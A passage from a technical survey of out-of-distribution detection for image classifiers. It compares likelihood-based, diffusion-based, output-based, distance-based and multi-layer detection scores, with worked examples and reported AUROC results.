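Here μ_L and σ_L are the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihood on training images, and μ_T and σ_T are those of the gradient length. With this score, CovariateFlow reached 74.9% on CIFAR-10 and 72.3% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, its result rose from 65.9% for the mildest corruptions to 81.7% for the most severe. Glow with the same score reached 69.3%, so most of the improvement over raw likelihood comes from the score and a smaller part from separating the frequencies.

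Low-level statistics thus dominate the likelihood, but this does not make it a reliable detector of low-level faults. The likelihood mostly measures how predictable the pixels are, and faults can make them more or less predictable.

### Diffusion models

Most of the studies above date from 2018 to 2021, when flows and PixelCNNs were among the leading image models. Diffusion models have since replaced them in most uses. A diffusion model is trained to estimate the clean image from a copy with varying amounts of random noise added. A detector can use an approximate likelihood derived from the model as its score, or it can add noise to a test image, let the network remove it, and use the remaining error.

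Both options have the old weakness. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) finds that separating CIFAR-10 further from SVHN by diffusion likelihood would require reducing the influence of background pixels. Javid and colleagues show why reconstruction error can fail as well. Let Δ be the average error on the anomalies minus the average error on normal images, with an ideal denoiser for the normal data. They prove that

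Δ = B + M.

M measures how much worse this denoiser does on the anomalies than an ideal denoiser made for them, so it is never negative. B compares how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise when each has its own ideal denoiser. If the anomalies are much easier, B is negative and can outweigh M.

The earlier Gaussian example behaves this way. If we mix a value v with noise in equal parts, we get v_noisy = √½ v + √½ ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. For data with variance 1, the ideal denoiser multiplies v_noisy by √½, and its average squared error is ¼v² + ¼. This error averages 0.5 for the normal data and about 0.31 for the anomalies with standard deviation 0.5, so the denoiser reconstructs the anomalies more accurately than the data it was made for. Javid and colleagues measured both terms in trained models, with either CIFAR set as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies,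 and found that M offset only 18% to 51% of the negative B.

The DUO detector uses the denoising network's internal responses in addition to its reconstruction error. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and measures how strongly the features in an intermediate layer react. This helps because reconstruction error alone can miss an anomaly that lies halfway between two separate clusters of normal data. Heavy noise hides which cluster an image came from, so the denoiser outputs something in the middle, which closely matches the anomaly. The uncertainty between the two clusters still shows up in the network's sensitivity to small changes. DUO scales both measures using normal images and then adds them.

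Here are some AUROC figures from their comparison, with the in-distribution set named first. DDPM-OOD detects out-of-distribution inputs by their reconstruction error, and EigenScore measures the denoiser's uncertainty about the clean image.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 54.5% | 55.8% | 48.0% |
| DDPM-OOD | 94.4% | 61.8% | 46.2% |
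| EigenScore | 81.0% | 88.0% | 64.2% |
| DUO | 98.6% | 87.6% | 65.7% |

DDPM-OOD does well on house numbers despite the argument about B and M, probably in part because it compares the image with its reconstruction using features from a pretrained network as well as pixel errors. On CIFAR-100 it is no better than the likelihood ratio of 2020. EigenScore and DUO are a real advance there, reaching 88%, far above anything that flows achieved without outlier exposure. However, both remain around 65% when CIFAR-100 is the normal set. Its hundred classes cover a wider range of objects, which may make CIFAR-10 images look less unfamiliar.

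Cancelling the background doesn't solve this problem for diffusion models either. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examines Projection Regret, a 2023 detector that compares an image with a version redrawn by a diffusion model, then repeats the process to cancel background statistics. It works well on images of house numbers, but its score falls sharply on CIFAR-100 because the backgrounds are like those of CIFAR-10 and the redrawn images are convincing.

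Likelihood models have detected new objects better when trained on features from pretrained networks instead of pixels. In 2020, Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on 1,792 features that a classifier pretrained on ImageNet computes from each image. Flows trained on the features of portraits or house numbers detected the other datasets almost perfectly, and the score for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose to 73%. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) uses the same approach with a diffusion model and finds that likelihood works well when the features group images by meaning. *Tippett-minimum Fusion* combines diffusion models over the features of several pretrained networks and reaches 94.2% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, compared with 66.8% for the flow-based likelihood ratio.

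A closer fit to the data doesn't guarantee better detection, even with such features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) fits Gaussians to the features of an ImageNet classifier and gradually replaces their measured covariance with one that treats all features alike. The likelihood of held-out ImageNet images falls at every step, while the AUROC for detecting new classes rises.

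## Scores taken from a trained classifier

A classifier already in use can also detect out-of-distribution inputs, because the features and class probabilities it computes for every image tend to differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This approach needs no second model, and the classifier keeps its accuracy because it is not retrained. Some detectors use the classifier's outputs, and others use the features of its penultimate layer, the last one before the outputs.

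### Scores from the outputs

Let h(x) be the list of features that the penultimate layer computes from an image x. The final layer combines them into one number per class, called a logit:

z_k = w_k · h(x) + b_k

Training sets the weights w_k and the constant b_k. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Three common detector scores use these numbers, with signs that make high values mark anomalies:

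- maximum softmax probability (MSP): S(x) = −max_k p_k;
- maximum logit: S(x) = −max_k z_k;
- energy: S(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k).

The largest logit dominates the sum in the energy, so with K classes the energy is never more than log K (0.69 for two classes) below the maximum-logit score.

Suppose the shelter's classifier receives images of an airplane, a badly lit cat that looks a little like a dog, and a fox. The logits below are invented for illustration.

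| Photograph | Logits (cat, dog) | Top probability | Top logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 6, 1 | 0.993 | 6 | −6.01 |
| ambiguous cat | 3, 2.5 | 0.622 | 3 | −3.47 |
| fox | 1, −4 | 0.993 | 1 | −1.01 |

MSP scores the airplane as far more familiar than the cat, and energy and the maximum logit rank the two in the same order. Changing the formula doesn't help because all three scores depend on the same logits, and the airplane has some feature that the network uses to recognise cats (perhaps a tail fin that resembles a pointed ear).

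The choice of formula does matter for the fox. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the fox's and the airplane's logits both differ by 5. MSP therefore gives the two photographs the same score, while the maximum logit and the energy rank the fox as the most anomalous of the three.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, explain why low logits are informative. During training, the feature vectors of known classes grow much longer than those of classes the network has never seen. A longer vector raises the correct logit and so reduces the training loss. When an image is hard to classify, a long vector could also produce a large logit for a wrong class, so training keeps the vector short. Unfamiliar objects tend to resemble these hard images, so their vectors are short too. Softmax removes much of the information about length. When Vaze and colleagues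 trained networks on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on the other four, AUROC was 90.1% with MSP and 93.6% with the maximum logit. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, note that the maximum logit's advantage can be substantial on ImageNet, which has many more classes.

MSP is useful for ranking images but is a poor measure of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits in 2016, the top probability averaged 91%. Real digits usually got higher values, so MSP still separated them from the noise with an AUROC of 90%. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the top probability averaged 77% on noise, with an AUROC of 88%, and 56% on photographs of scenes, with an AUROC of 91%. Noise is about as extreme as a sensory anomaly can be,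 yet it was slightly harder to detect than ordinary photographs of unfamiliar content.

### Distances between features

The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a cloud of points in the space of features. To build the detector, an engineer runs the training images through the network and computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class. The deviations of all images from their class means then give one shared covariance matrix Σ. The score of a new image is its squared distance to the nearest class mean, in units that Σ sets:

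S(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, an image 2 units from the mean in the first feature gets a score of 2²/4 = 1, while an image 2 units away in the second gets 2²/0.25 = 16. The score therefore gives the most weight to the directions in which training images vary least, whether or not those directions are relevant to new objects.

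The score worked well on small datasets but at first worked poorly on ImageNet. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, later work fixed much of this problem by dividing each feature vector by its length before computing the means and covariance.

The nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume that a class forms one compact cloud. The engineer stores the normalised feature vector ĥ = h/‖h‖ of every training image, and the score is the distance from the new image to the k-th closest of them:

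S(x) = ‖ĥ(x) − ĥ_(k)‖

If the features of cats form two separate clusters, one for kittens and one for adults, the class mean lies in the empty space between them. An anomaly at the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, but its nearest neighbours are far away. Using the distance to the k-th neighbour instead of the closest prevents a single odd training image from making inputs near it look familiar.

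MSP is more likely than a distance score to flag an ambiguous cat as OOD. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe. MSP separated OOD images from correctly classified ImageNet photographs with an average AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7%. For the nearest-neighbour score, the figures were 89.1% and 84.0%. MSP was much better at failure detection, or flagging the classifier's own mistakes, with 84.8% against 63.2%. A user who wants to catch errors of any kind therefore has reason to prefer MSP, but distances are better for finding new objects without flagging every difficult cat.

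None of these scores shows what kind of anomaly an input is. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) plots the Mahalanobis and energy scores of several kinds of OOD input for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The scores for each kind differ clearly from those for normal images but overlap heavily with those for the other kinds.

### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that changing the formula cannot make these scores reliable. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that separate the two. It may never learn a feature that separates both animals from airplanes, because that feature would not improve its predictions during training. Distance-based scores measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, and output-based scores measure uncertainty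 about which known label to assign. Neither is the probability that the image came from a different distribution, and either can be high for a normal image or low for an anomaly.

Li and colleagues showed the problem with distances by training a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, then testing it on dogs. The network classified 95% of test images from the three trained classes correctly, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Fur, legs and a face are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so the network could classify its training images without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

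The same thing can happen with outputs. A small network trained on automobiles and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks. The opposite error, treating a normal image as anomalous, is also common. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so uncertainty about their labels is reasonable. Li and colleagues used scores from the outputs to separate such photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from new classes that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) collected to resemble ImageNet in style. The AUROC was only about 60%.

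A broader test covered 14 networks and three OOD sets, with the threshold chosen so that 95% of normal ImageNet photographs passed. MSP, maximum logit, energy and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) each let through more than 60% of the OOD images on average.

The language experiment is weaker evidence. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another failed to flag at least 95% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions, which is no better than guessing. But these pairs have the same possible labels as the training data, so the shift is in style. If the model still judges the pairs correctly, a user may not want them flagged.

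Li and colleagues point out that good classifiers are designed to ignore many changes of this kind. Convolutional networks respond in much the same way when an object moves across the picture, and engineers often train them on altered copies of images to keep their predictions stable. The better this works for stripes, the less the stripes affect the outputs, so a score based on those outputs will not flag a striped cat that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence.

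Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called an oracle probe, to separate ImageNet features from those of a single OOD set, in order to find out how much of the error comes from the features themselves. They tested it on other images from the same two sources. Because a real detector has no examples from the OOD set to learn from, they treat the probe's remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses these features. On the harder sets, even the probe could not separate the two sources cleanly.

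The limit described as "irreducible" applies to a linear probe on the features of the penultimate layer, so a detector that also uses earlier layers might do better. The features may also contain less information about new objects than the probe's success suggests, because the probe can exploit differences in style between two collections of photographs.

A second experiment examined information that the features contain but the detector cannot pick out. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Li and colleagues applied it to normal and OOD features together, kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number worked best, and computed the Mahalanobis distance from those alone. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly the whole gap to the probe.

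The useful directions differed between OOD sets. In one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection there but worsened it for textures and for iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things. An engineer who doesn't know which anomalies will arrive can't tell which directions to keep. More elaborate distance scores, designed to discount irrelevant directions using only normal data, improved detection little or not at all for vision transformers.

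### Scale, ensembles and outlier exposure

Larger networks trained on more varied data learn more features, and some of these help to detect new objects. With the threshold again set to pass 95% of normal photographs, the maximum logit of a ResNet-18 failed to detect 84.6% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. For a very large DINOv2 vision transformer, pretrained on internet-scale data, it missed 44.8%. The irreducible error in the large model's features was still above 5%.

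Some of the apparent benefit of pretraining arises because the networks have already seen the supposedly new classes during pretraining. ImageNet-OOD takes its classes from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet. Li and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K showed a jump in performance on ImageNet-OOD, with hardly any change in ordinary accuracy.

Combining scores also did not reliably improve detection. Summing the normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores helped some networks detect textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

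Ensembles add a measure of disagreement. Several networks trained on the same data should agree about familiar images, but they may differ on unfamiliar ones. With H for entropy, Θ for the networks' parameters and p for a network's predicted probabilities,

H(average of p) = average of H(p) + I(Y; Θ).

The last term, the mutual information between the label and the parameters, measures the disagreement and is called epistemic uncertainty. If one network gives a fox the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another gives it (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the disagreement contributes 0.53 bits. But if both networks give the airplane (0.993, 0.007), they do not disagree, and the term is zero.

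Li and colleagues add that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, because more data leaves less doubt about the right parameters, while the number of unfamiliar objects in the world stays the same. In their experiment with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made OOD detection worse. The experiment covered only uncertainty about the final layer, so it is weaker evidence about ensembles of whole networks. In a test by Vaze and colleagues, an ensemble of five networks raised AUROC on new Tiny ImageNet classes from 83.0% to 84.0%.

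Outlier exposure, which helped flows with CIFAR-100, also works with classifiers. The training loss then has one term for labelled normal images and one for the unlabelled outliers:

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)].

Here f is the classifier, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, y is the correct label, and u assigns the same probability to every class. The constant α sets the weight of the outlier loss. For the airplane with logits (6, 1), the outlier loss is the average of −log 0.993 and −log 0.007, or about 2.5. If the logits were equal, the loss would be log 2 ≈ 0.69, its lowest possible value. Training therefore pushes the network toward giving both classes similar probabilities when the input is an airplane, so that MSP flags it.

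Li and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure and one without. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most test sets with new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy on normal images. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on images of the familiar classes that came from other collections or had artificial faults such as noise and blur. For a shelter that needs correct labels for blurred or striped cats, this loss could outweigh the gain in detecting foxes.

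An extra class for "anything else" depends even more obviously on the choice of examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network assigned bottles and cans to that class but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

### Better classifiers and new classes

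Vaze and colleagues reported more hopeful results in 2021 for open-set recognition, in which a network must classify images of known classes and reject those of new ones. Networks that were more accurate on known classes also tended to have a higher AUROC for detecting new ones. The correlation was 0.95 across several small datasets. On ImageNet, across networks of many designs, it was 0.88 for new classes close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant classes. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

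Their explanation starts from calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. In theory, the usual training loss leads to perfect calibration with unlimited data, so a network with lower error should also be better calibrated. If low confidence indicates a new class, a better network should detect new classes more reliably. The argument assumes this link between low confidence and new classes, since calibration concerns images from the known distribution and doesn't guarantee low confidence on images of new classes.

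The practical gains were nevertheless large. Earlier papers compared their methods with an MSP baseline that reached only 57.7% on Tiny ImageNet. Longer training, more varied image augmentation, other standard techniques and the use of the maximum logit raised this to 83.0%. The improved baseline matched or beat the specialised detectors of the time on most datasets.

These results are compatible with the argument of Li and colleagues, who found a similar trend across 54 networks, at least for those with low to moderate accuracy. Better classifiers tend to be better detectors, but this correlation doesn't show that their errors will disappear. Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet network, with an accuracy of 78.8%, had an AUROC of 78.7% on the distant classes and 72.8% on the close ones.

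The number and choice of training classes may explain why the two papers sound so different. A network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes often has to tell several animals apart, so it learns more about animals than one trained on cats, airplanes and trucks. Vaze and colleagues similarly criticise tests that train a network on four kinds of vehicle and then present bees and babies as new classes. They doubt that such a network can learn what defines a class, and suspect that its score may respond to low-level differences between the images.

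They also noticed that the trend became less clear at very high accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues examined this with their 56 versions of ResNet-50, which differ only in how they were trained. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard recipe (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Some recipes that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, pack the features closer together and narrow the range of the largest logits, which makes normal and OOD images harder to tell apart. Higher accuracy alone therefore doesn't reliably mean better detection. The main comparison covers a single network design, although a preliminary test with vision transformers gave similar results.

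### How far the objections reach

A faulty test can make a working detector appear to fail. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports such a case, found by accident, and presents it as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument. On scanned documents, a detector based on how the features change when parts of the network are switched off had an AUROC of 32.6%. The supposedly new class, memos, had been among the training classes, so the detector was right to treat memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, AUROC rose to 91.1%. An ordinary Mahalanobis distance reached 93.7%, and between 86% and 91% on three other document classes left out in the same way.

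This fault doesn't explain the results of Li and colleagues, whose dogs were absent from training. Balachandran looked for signs of it in 24 standard pairs of datasets and found them only in CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, a pair that appears to be difficult for other reasons. The corrected tests also support part of the original argument. When the new class was a newsgroup about Apple hardware, detectors without examples of it reached only 51% to 60%, while a linear probe with examples reached 88%.

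Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measure how much a detector gains from examples of anomalies when the anomalies that arrive later are of another kind. They fitted detectors to half of one OOD set and tested them on the other half, then repeated the test with detectors fitted only to other OOD sets. For comparison they used VarRatio, which needs no OOD data. With d_c for the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c, computed from normalised features, its score is

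S(x) = log min_c d_c − log Var_c(d_c).

An image gets a high score if it is far from every class mean, or if it is roughly the same distance from every class. The table gives average AUROC over 11 ImageNet networks and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100.

| Detector | ImageNet, same OOD set | ImageNet, unseen OOD set | CIFAR-100, same OOD set | CIFAR-100, unseen OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
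| VarRatio, no OOD data | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Linear fit to the features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

A probe can reach 98.9% and 94.5% when it is fitted on the same set of anomalies it is tested on. Most of that advantage disappears when the test anomalies come from a set not used for fitting. On ImageNet the fitted detector still leads VarRatio by 2.5 points, but on CIFAR-100 it does worse than if it had been fitted without any anomalies.

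A formula accounts for the loss. Let Δ be the average displacement of the new OOD set from the normal images in feature space, and θ the angle between Δ and the displacement of the sets used for fitting. The separation between normal and OOD scores, in standard deviations, falls by

‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ).

If foxes and airplanes lie in the same direction from the training data, θ is zero and a detector fitted to airplanes loses nothing when applied to foxes. If their directions are at right angles, the detector is useless for foxes. On ImageNet, the cosine of θ averaged 0.42 for measurements that show which class an image is near and 0.91 for measurements that don't. Lee and Kang conclude that the fitted detectors mostly learn where a particular OOD set lies among the known classes.

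This supports the claim of Li and colleagues that the most useful features depend on the anomalies, but it also shows that the claim has limits. VarRatio ranks about nine in ten ImageNet pairs correctly without any examples of anomalies, although this average includes sets that clearly differ from ImageNet. A single constant chosen on a separate validation set also worked on other OOD sets with no measurable loss.

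Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier help engineers choose a score by predicting a shortlist of suitable detectors for a new network. The prediction uses only eight measurements of the network's features, such as how tightly each class clusters and how evenly the class means are spaced. The shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best possible choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the strongest single detector. However, choosing a better score does not add features that the network never learned.

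Such missing information may be a bigger problem outside image classification. *MOOD* (2026) tests detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that used no OOD examples had a median AUROC within one percentage point of guessing. Even linear probes trained with supervision averaged only 54.3%.

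## Which layers respond to which kind of anomaly

Earlier layers may contain information about an anomaly that the penultimate layer has lost, so some detectors compute scores at several layers. If early layers respond to edges and textures and late layers respond to objects, a striped cat should stand out in the early layers and a fox in the late ones.

Filter size is one reason to expect this. With 3 × 3 filters, a first-layer response depends on 3 × 3 pixels and a second-layer response on 5 × 5. Such a small window can contain part of a stripe but not a muzzle. Suppose an edge filter has an average response of 0.1 on ordinary pictures, and stripes raise the response to 1 at a fifth of the positions. The average becomes 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28, nearly three times the usual value. A clean photograph of a fox has about the usual amount of fur and shadow, so its average stays close to 0.1.

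In later layers, each response depends on much of the image, so an unfamiliar animal can affect it. The stripes may fade in these layers because they don't help the network tell cats from dogs.

### Responses at different depths

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, looked for this pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. For every image, they recorded the largest single response at the end of each of the network's four main blocks of layers, then compared histograms of these values for familiar and unfamiliar images.

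The histograms for the six held-out classes largely matched those of normal test images in the early blocks and differed only in later ones. This makes sense because all ten classes come from the same collection and have similar edges and textures. House numbers from SVHN produced very different responses in the early blocks but more normal ones in the later blocks. A detector at the end of the network might therefore miss house numbers that a detector in the early blocks would catch.

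In networks trained with outlier exposure, unfamiliar images looked much like normal ones in the early blocks and became easier to tell apart from them in the later blocks. The depth at which an anomaly shows up thus depends on both the training and the anomaly.

These histograms give only qualitative evidence. The largest response is also a crude summary of a block, because stripes could raise thousands of small responses without changing the largest one. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in both content and style, so they don't show what a purely sensory anomaly would do.

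In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) included such anomalies in a test of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. On each of four layers, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates the layer's responses into a long list of features, only some of which are active for any one image. Each layer's score is the cosine similarity between an image's features and the average features of the class that the classifier predicts. Low scores mark anomalies.

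Photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar faults were easier to detect at earlier layers than at the last one, as were images of textures. At two of the earlier layers, the faulty photographs formed separate clusters by type of fault, while at the last layer they largely overlapped with normal photographs. NINCO, a set of photographs of new classes, was easiest to detect at the last layer.

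ImageNet-R is an exception to the simple rule. It contains artistic renditions of familiar classes, yet the last layer detected it best. This may be because a drawing can change an animal's outline and proportions as well as its texture.

### Learning how much weight to give each layer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built an early detector of this kind. At the end of each block ℓ, they average every filter's responses over the image and compute the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The final score is a weighted sum of these distances:

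S(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ S_ℓ(x)

Logistic regression chooses the weights α_ℓ that best separate normal images from example anomalies. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using all blocks instead of only the final features raised AUROC on SVHN from 93.9% to 98.4%.

Early features often gave better scores than the final ones, even for scenes and Tiny ImageNet, which mostly show unfamiliar objects. If later layers were better at detecting semantic anomalies, the final features should have given better scores. However, the detector may be responding to traces of how the images were collected, a problem Ahmed and Courville warned about.

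The example anomalies came from the same datasets as the test anomalies, an advantage that few users have. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test using adversarial images as the examples, which are normal images with small pixel changes calculated to make the classifier fail. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The multi-layer detector here also adjusts each test image slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class mean, which affects normal images more than anomalies.

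| Anomalies | MSP | Weights from the same anomalies | Weights from adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 79.5% | 98.4% | 84.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.2% | 98.2% | 87.9% |
| LSUN scenes | 75.8% | 98.2% | 82.3% |

Without suitable examples, the detector loses much of its lead over MSP, though not always. With DenseNet, a different architecture, AUROC on LSUN fell only from 98.0% to 97.9%.

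The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector did far worse in the OpenOOD benchmark. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it scored 77.4% on SVHN and 61.3% on CIFAR-100, while the energy score of the logits reached 91.8% and 86.4%. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), who quote these figures in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, suspect that features in hidden layers don't follow the Gaussian distributions that the Mahalanobis distance assumes.

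### What the best hidden layer could achieve

Guglielmo and Masana instead apply the energy formula to each hidden layer, using the layer's responses in place of the logits. To find out how much a hidden layer could contribute, they measured the AUROC of every layer on the test anomalies and kept the best. Some layers gave anomalies lower energies than normal images, so they also used the test anomalies to choose the direction of the score. Here are some results for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

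| Anomalies | Energy of the logits | Best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 88.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| SVHN | 91.8% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 84.4% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 71.3% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with changed brightness | 56.5% | 83.0% |

The gain is small for the new classes in CIFAR-100 and large for most artificial faults. Averaged over all 19 fault types, AUROC rises from 78.0% to 93.9%. The fault tests used separately trained and less accurate networks, so only comparisons within a row are fair. The initial layers detected faults well, while the best layers for detecting new classes tended to come later.

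With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the logits detected near-OOD images better than any hidden layer, scoring 80.9% against 71.6% for the best hidden layer. On ImageNet, however, the best hidden layer outperformed the logits even on near-OOD images, for all three network designs compared.

A user who doesn't know the anomalies in advance can't choose a layer in this way. Guglielmo and Masana tried to avoid the choice by collecting the energies of all layers into one list per image and comparing it with the lists for training images. The best version, which uses nearest neighbours, averaged 85.1% on near-OOD and 89.0% on far-OOD images, lower than the 87.6% and 91.2% reached with the logits alone.

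They also tried outlier exposure at every hidden convolutional layer, training the network to give ImageNet photographs higher energies than CIFAR-10 photographs. Far-OOD detection improved from 84.9% to 98.5%, but accuracy on normal images fell from 82.3% to 78.2%. The effect on fault detection was erratic, with AUROC rising from 85.8% to 98.1% for glass blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, but falling from 89.8% to 76.0% for Gaussian blur. Training on unfamiliar photographs therefore doesn't reliably prepare hidden layers to detect sensory anomalies.

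### Squares, rings and pacemakers

The best layer for detection can vary even among anomalies in the same kind of image. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, trained a ResNet-18 to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They added grey squares at random positions in other X-rays. The Mahalanobis distance detected the squares better in earlier layers and did poorly at the last hidden layer, where researchers commonly measure it. White rings were easiest to detect at a different depth. Fitting the layer weights to one shape could worsen detection of the other.

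Real anomalies gave similar results. Some networks learned to recognise fluid around the lungs using only scans without medical devices, and were then tested on scans with pacemakers. Others learned the same task from men's scans alone and had to flag women's scans.

| Source of the distance in ResNet-18 | Pacemakers | Women's scans |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Sum over all layers | 64.5% | 64.3% |
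| Sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Best single position, chosen using the anomalies | 75.1% | 72.2% |

Pacemakers were easiest to detect after the network's 51st operation, and women's scans after the 44th. In a second network design, VGG16, both were easiest to detect in the deepest part of the network, so the best position depends on the network's design.

An unweighted sum of the layers' distances can hide an anomaly that affects only an early layer. If a layer's M features follow the Gaussian assumption, the squared Mahalanobis distance of normal images averages M, with a standard deviation of √(2M). That is about 11 for an early layer with 64 features and 32 for a late layer with 512. Suppose stripes raise the early layer's distance by three standard deviations, or 34. If the two distances are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of √(128 + 1,024) ≈ 34,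 so the same increase is only one standard deviation of the sum. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes a detector for chest X-rays that divides each layer's distance by its number of channels for this reason.

Anthony and Kamnitsas instead standardise each distance, using its mean and standard deviation on the training images. With this correction, the stripes would raise the sum by 3/√2 ≈ 2.1 standard deviations. Their detector adds up the distances separately within each of four sections of the network and flags an image if any section's sum exceeds that section's threshold. On pacemakers and women's scans together, it had a balanced accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a weighted sum over layers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of anomalies detected and the share of normal images accepted.

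The thresholds were chosen using the same kinds of anomaly as the test, so 71.4% is closer to an upper bound than to what a hospital could expect. Adding detectors also produces more false alarms. If four independent detectors each flag 5% of normal scans, together they flag about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴).

### Choosing layers without example anomalies

Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, choose layers using only unlabelled normal images. Their detector is built on CLIP and uses the probability that a picture matches the closest of the user's class names. They compute this score at several layers and average the results. To compare combinations of layers, they sort the scores of normal images into bins and calculate the entropy,

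H = −Σ_b p_b log p_b,

where p_b is the share of scores in bin b. They choose the combination with the lowest entropy, which always has to include the last layer. If the scores are spread evenly over four bins, H is log 4 ≈ 1.39, and if they all fall into one bin, H is zero.

With ImageNet as the normal data, using the chosen layers together raised average AUROC for one CLIP model from 90.8% to 93.5%. The gain was largest for textures, from 86.2% to 94.8%, while AUROC on one set of scenes fell from 92.6% to 89.7%. No single layer did as well, and in most of the models tested, the last layer was the best one to use alone. This comparison puts early layers at a disadvantage because their features pass through a final projection trained for the last layer.

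Low entropy doesn't guarantee good detection. A layer that gave every image the same score would have zero entropy but couldn't separate normal images from anomalous ones. The result also depends on the number of bins. Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, found that changing this number could lower AUROC on brain scans by up to 19.3 percentage points. They average the entropies for 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins, which made the choice of layer more stable.

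In their tests, the best depth also depended on the type of image. Early layers worked best for microscope images of tissue, in which texture matters most, and middle layers worked best for brain scans. On the tissue images, the improved method reached 97.4% for far-OOD data but only 54.6% for near-OOD data. With a second medical model, it scored 36.4% on the near-OOD data, worse than the last layer alone (52.7%).

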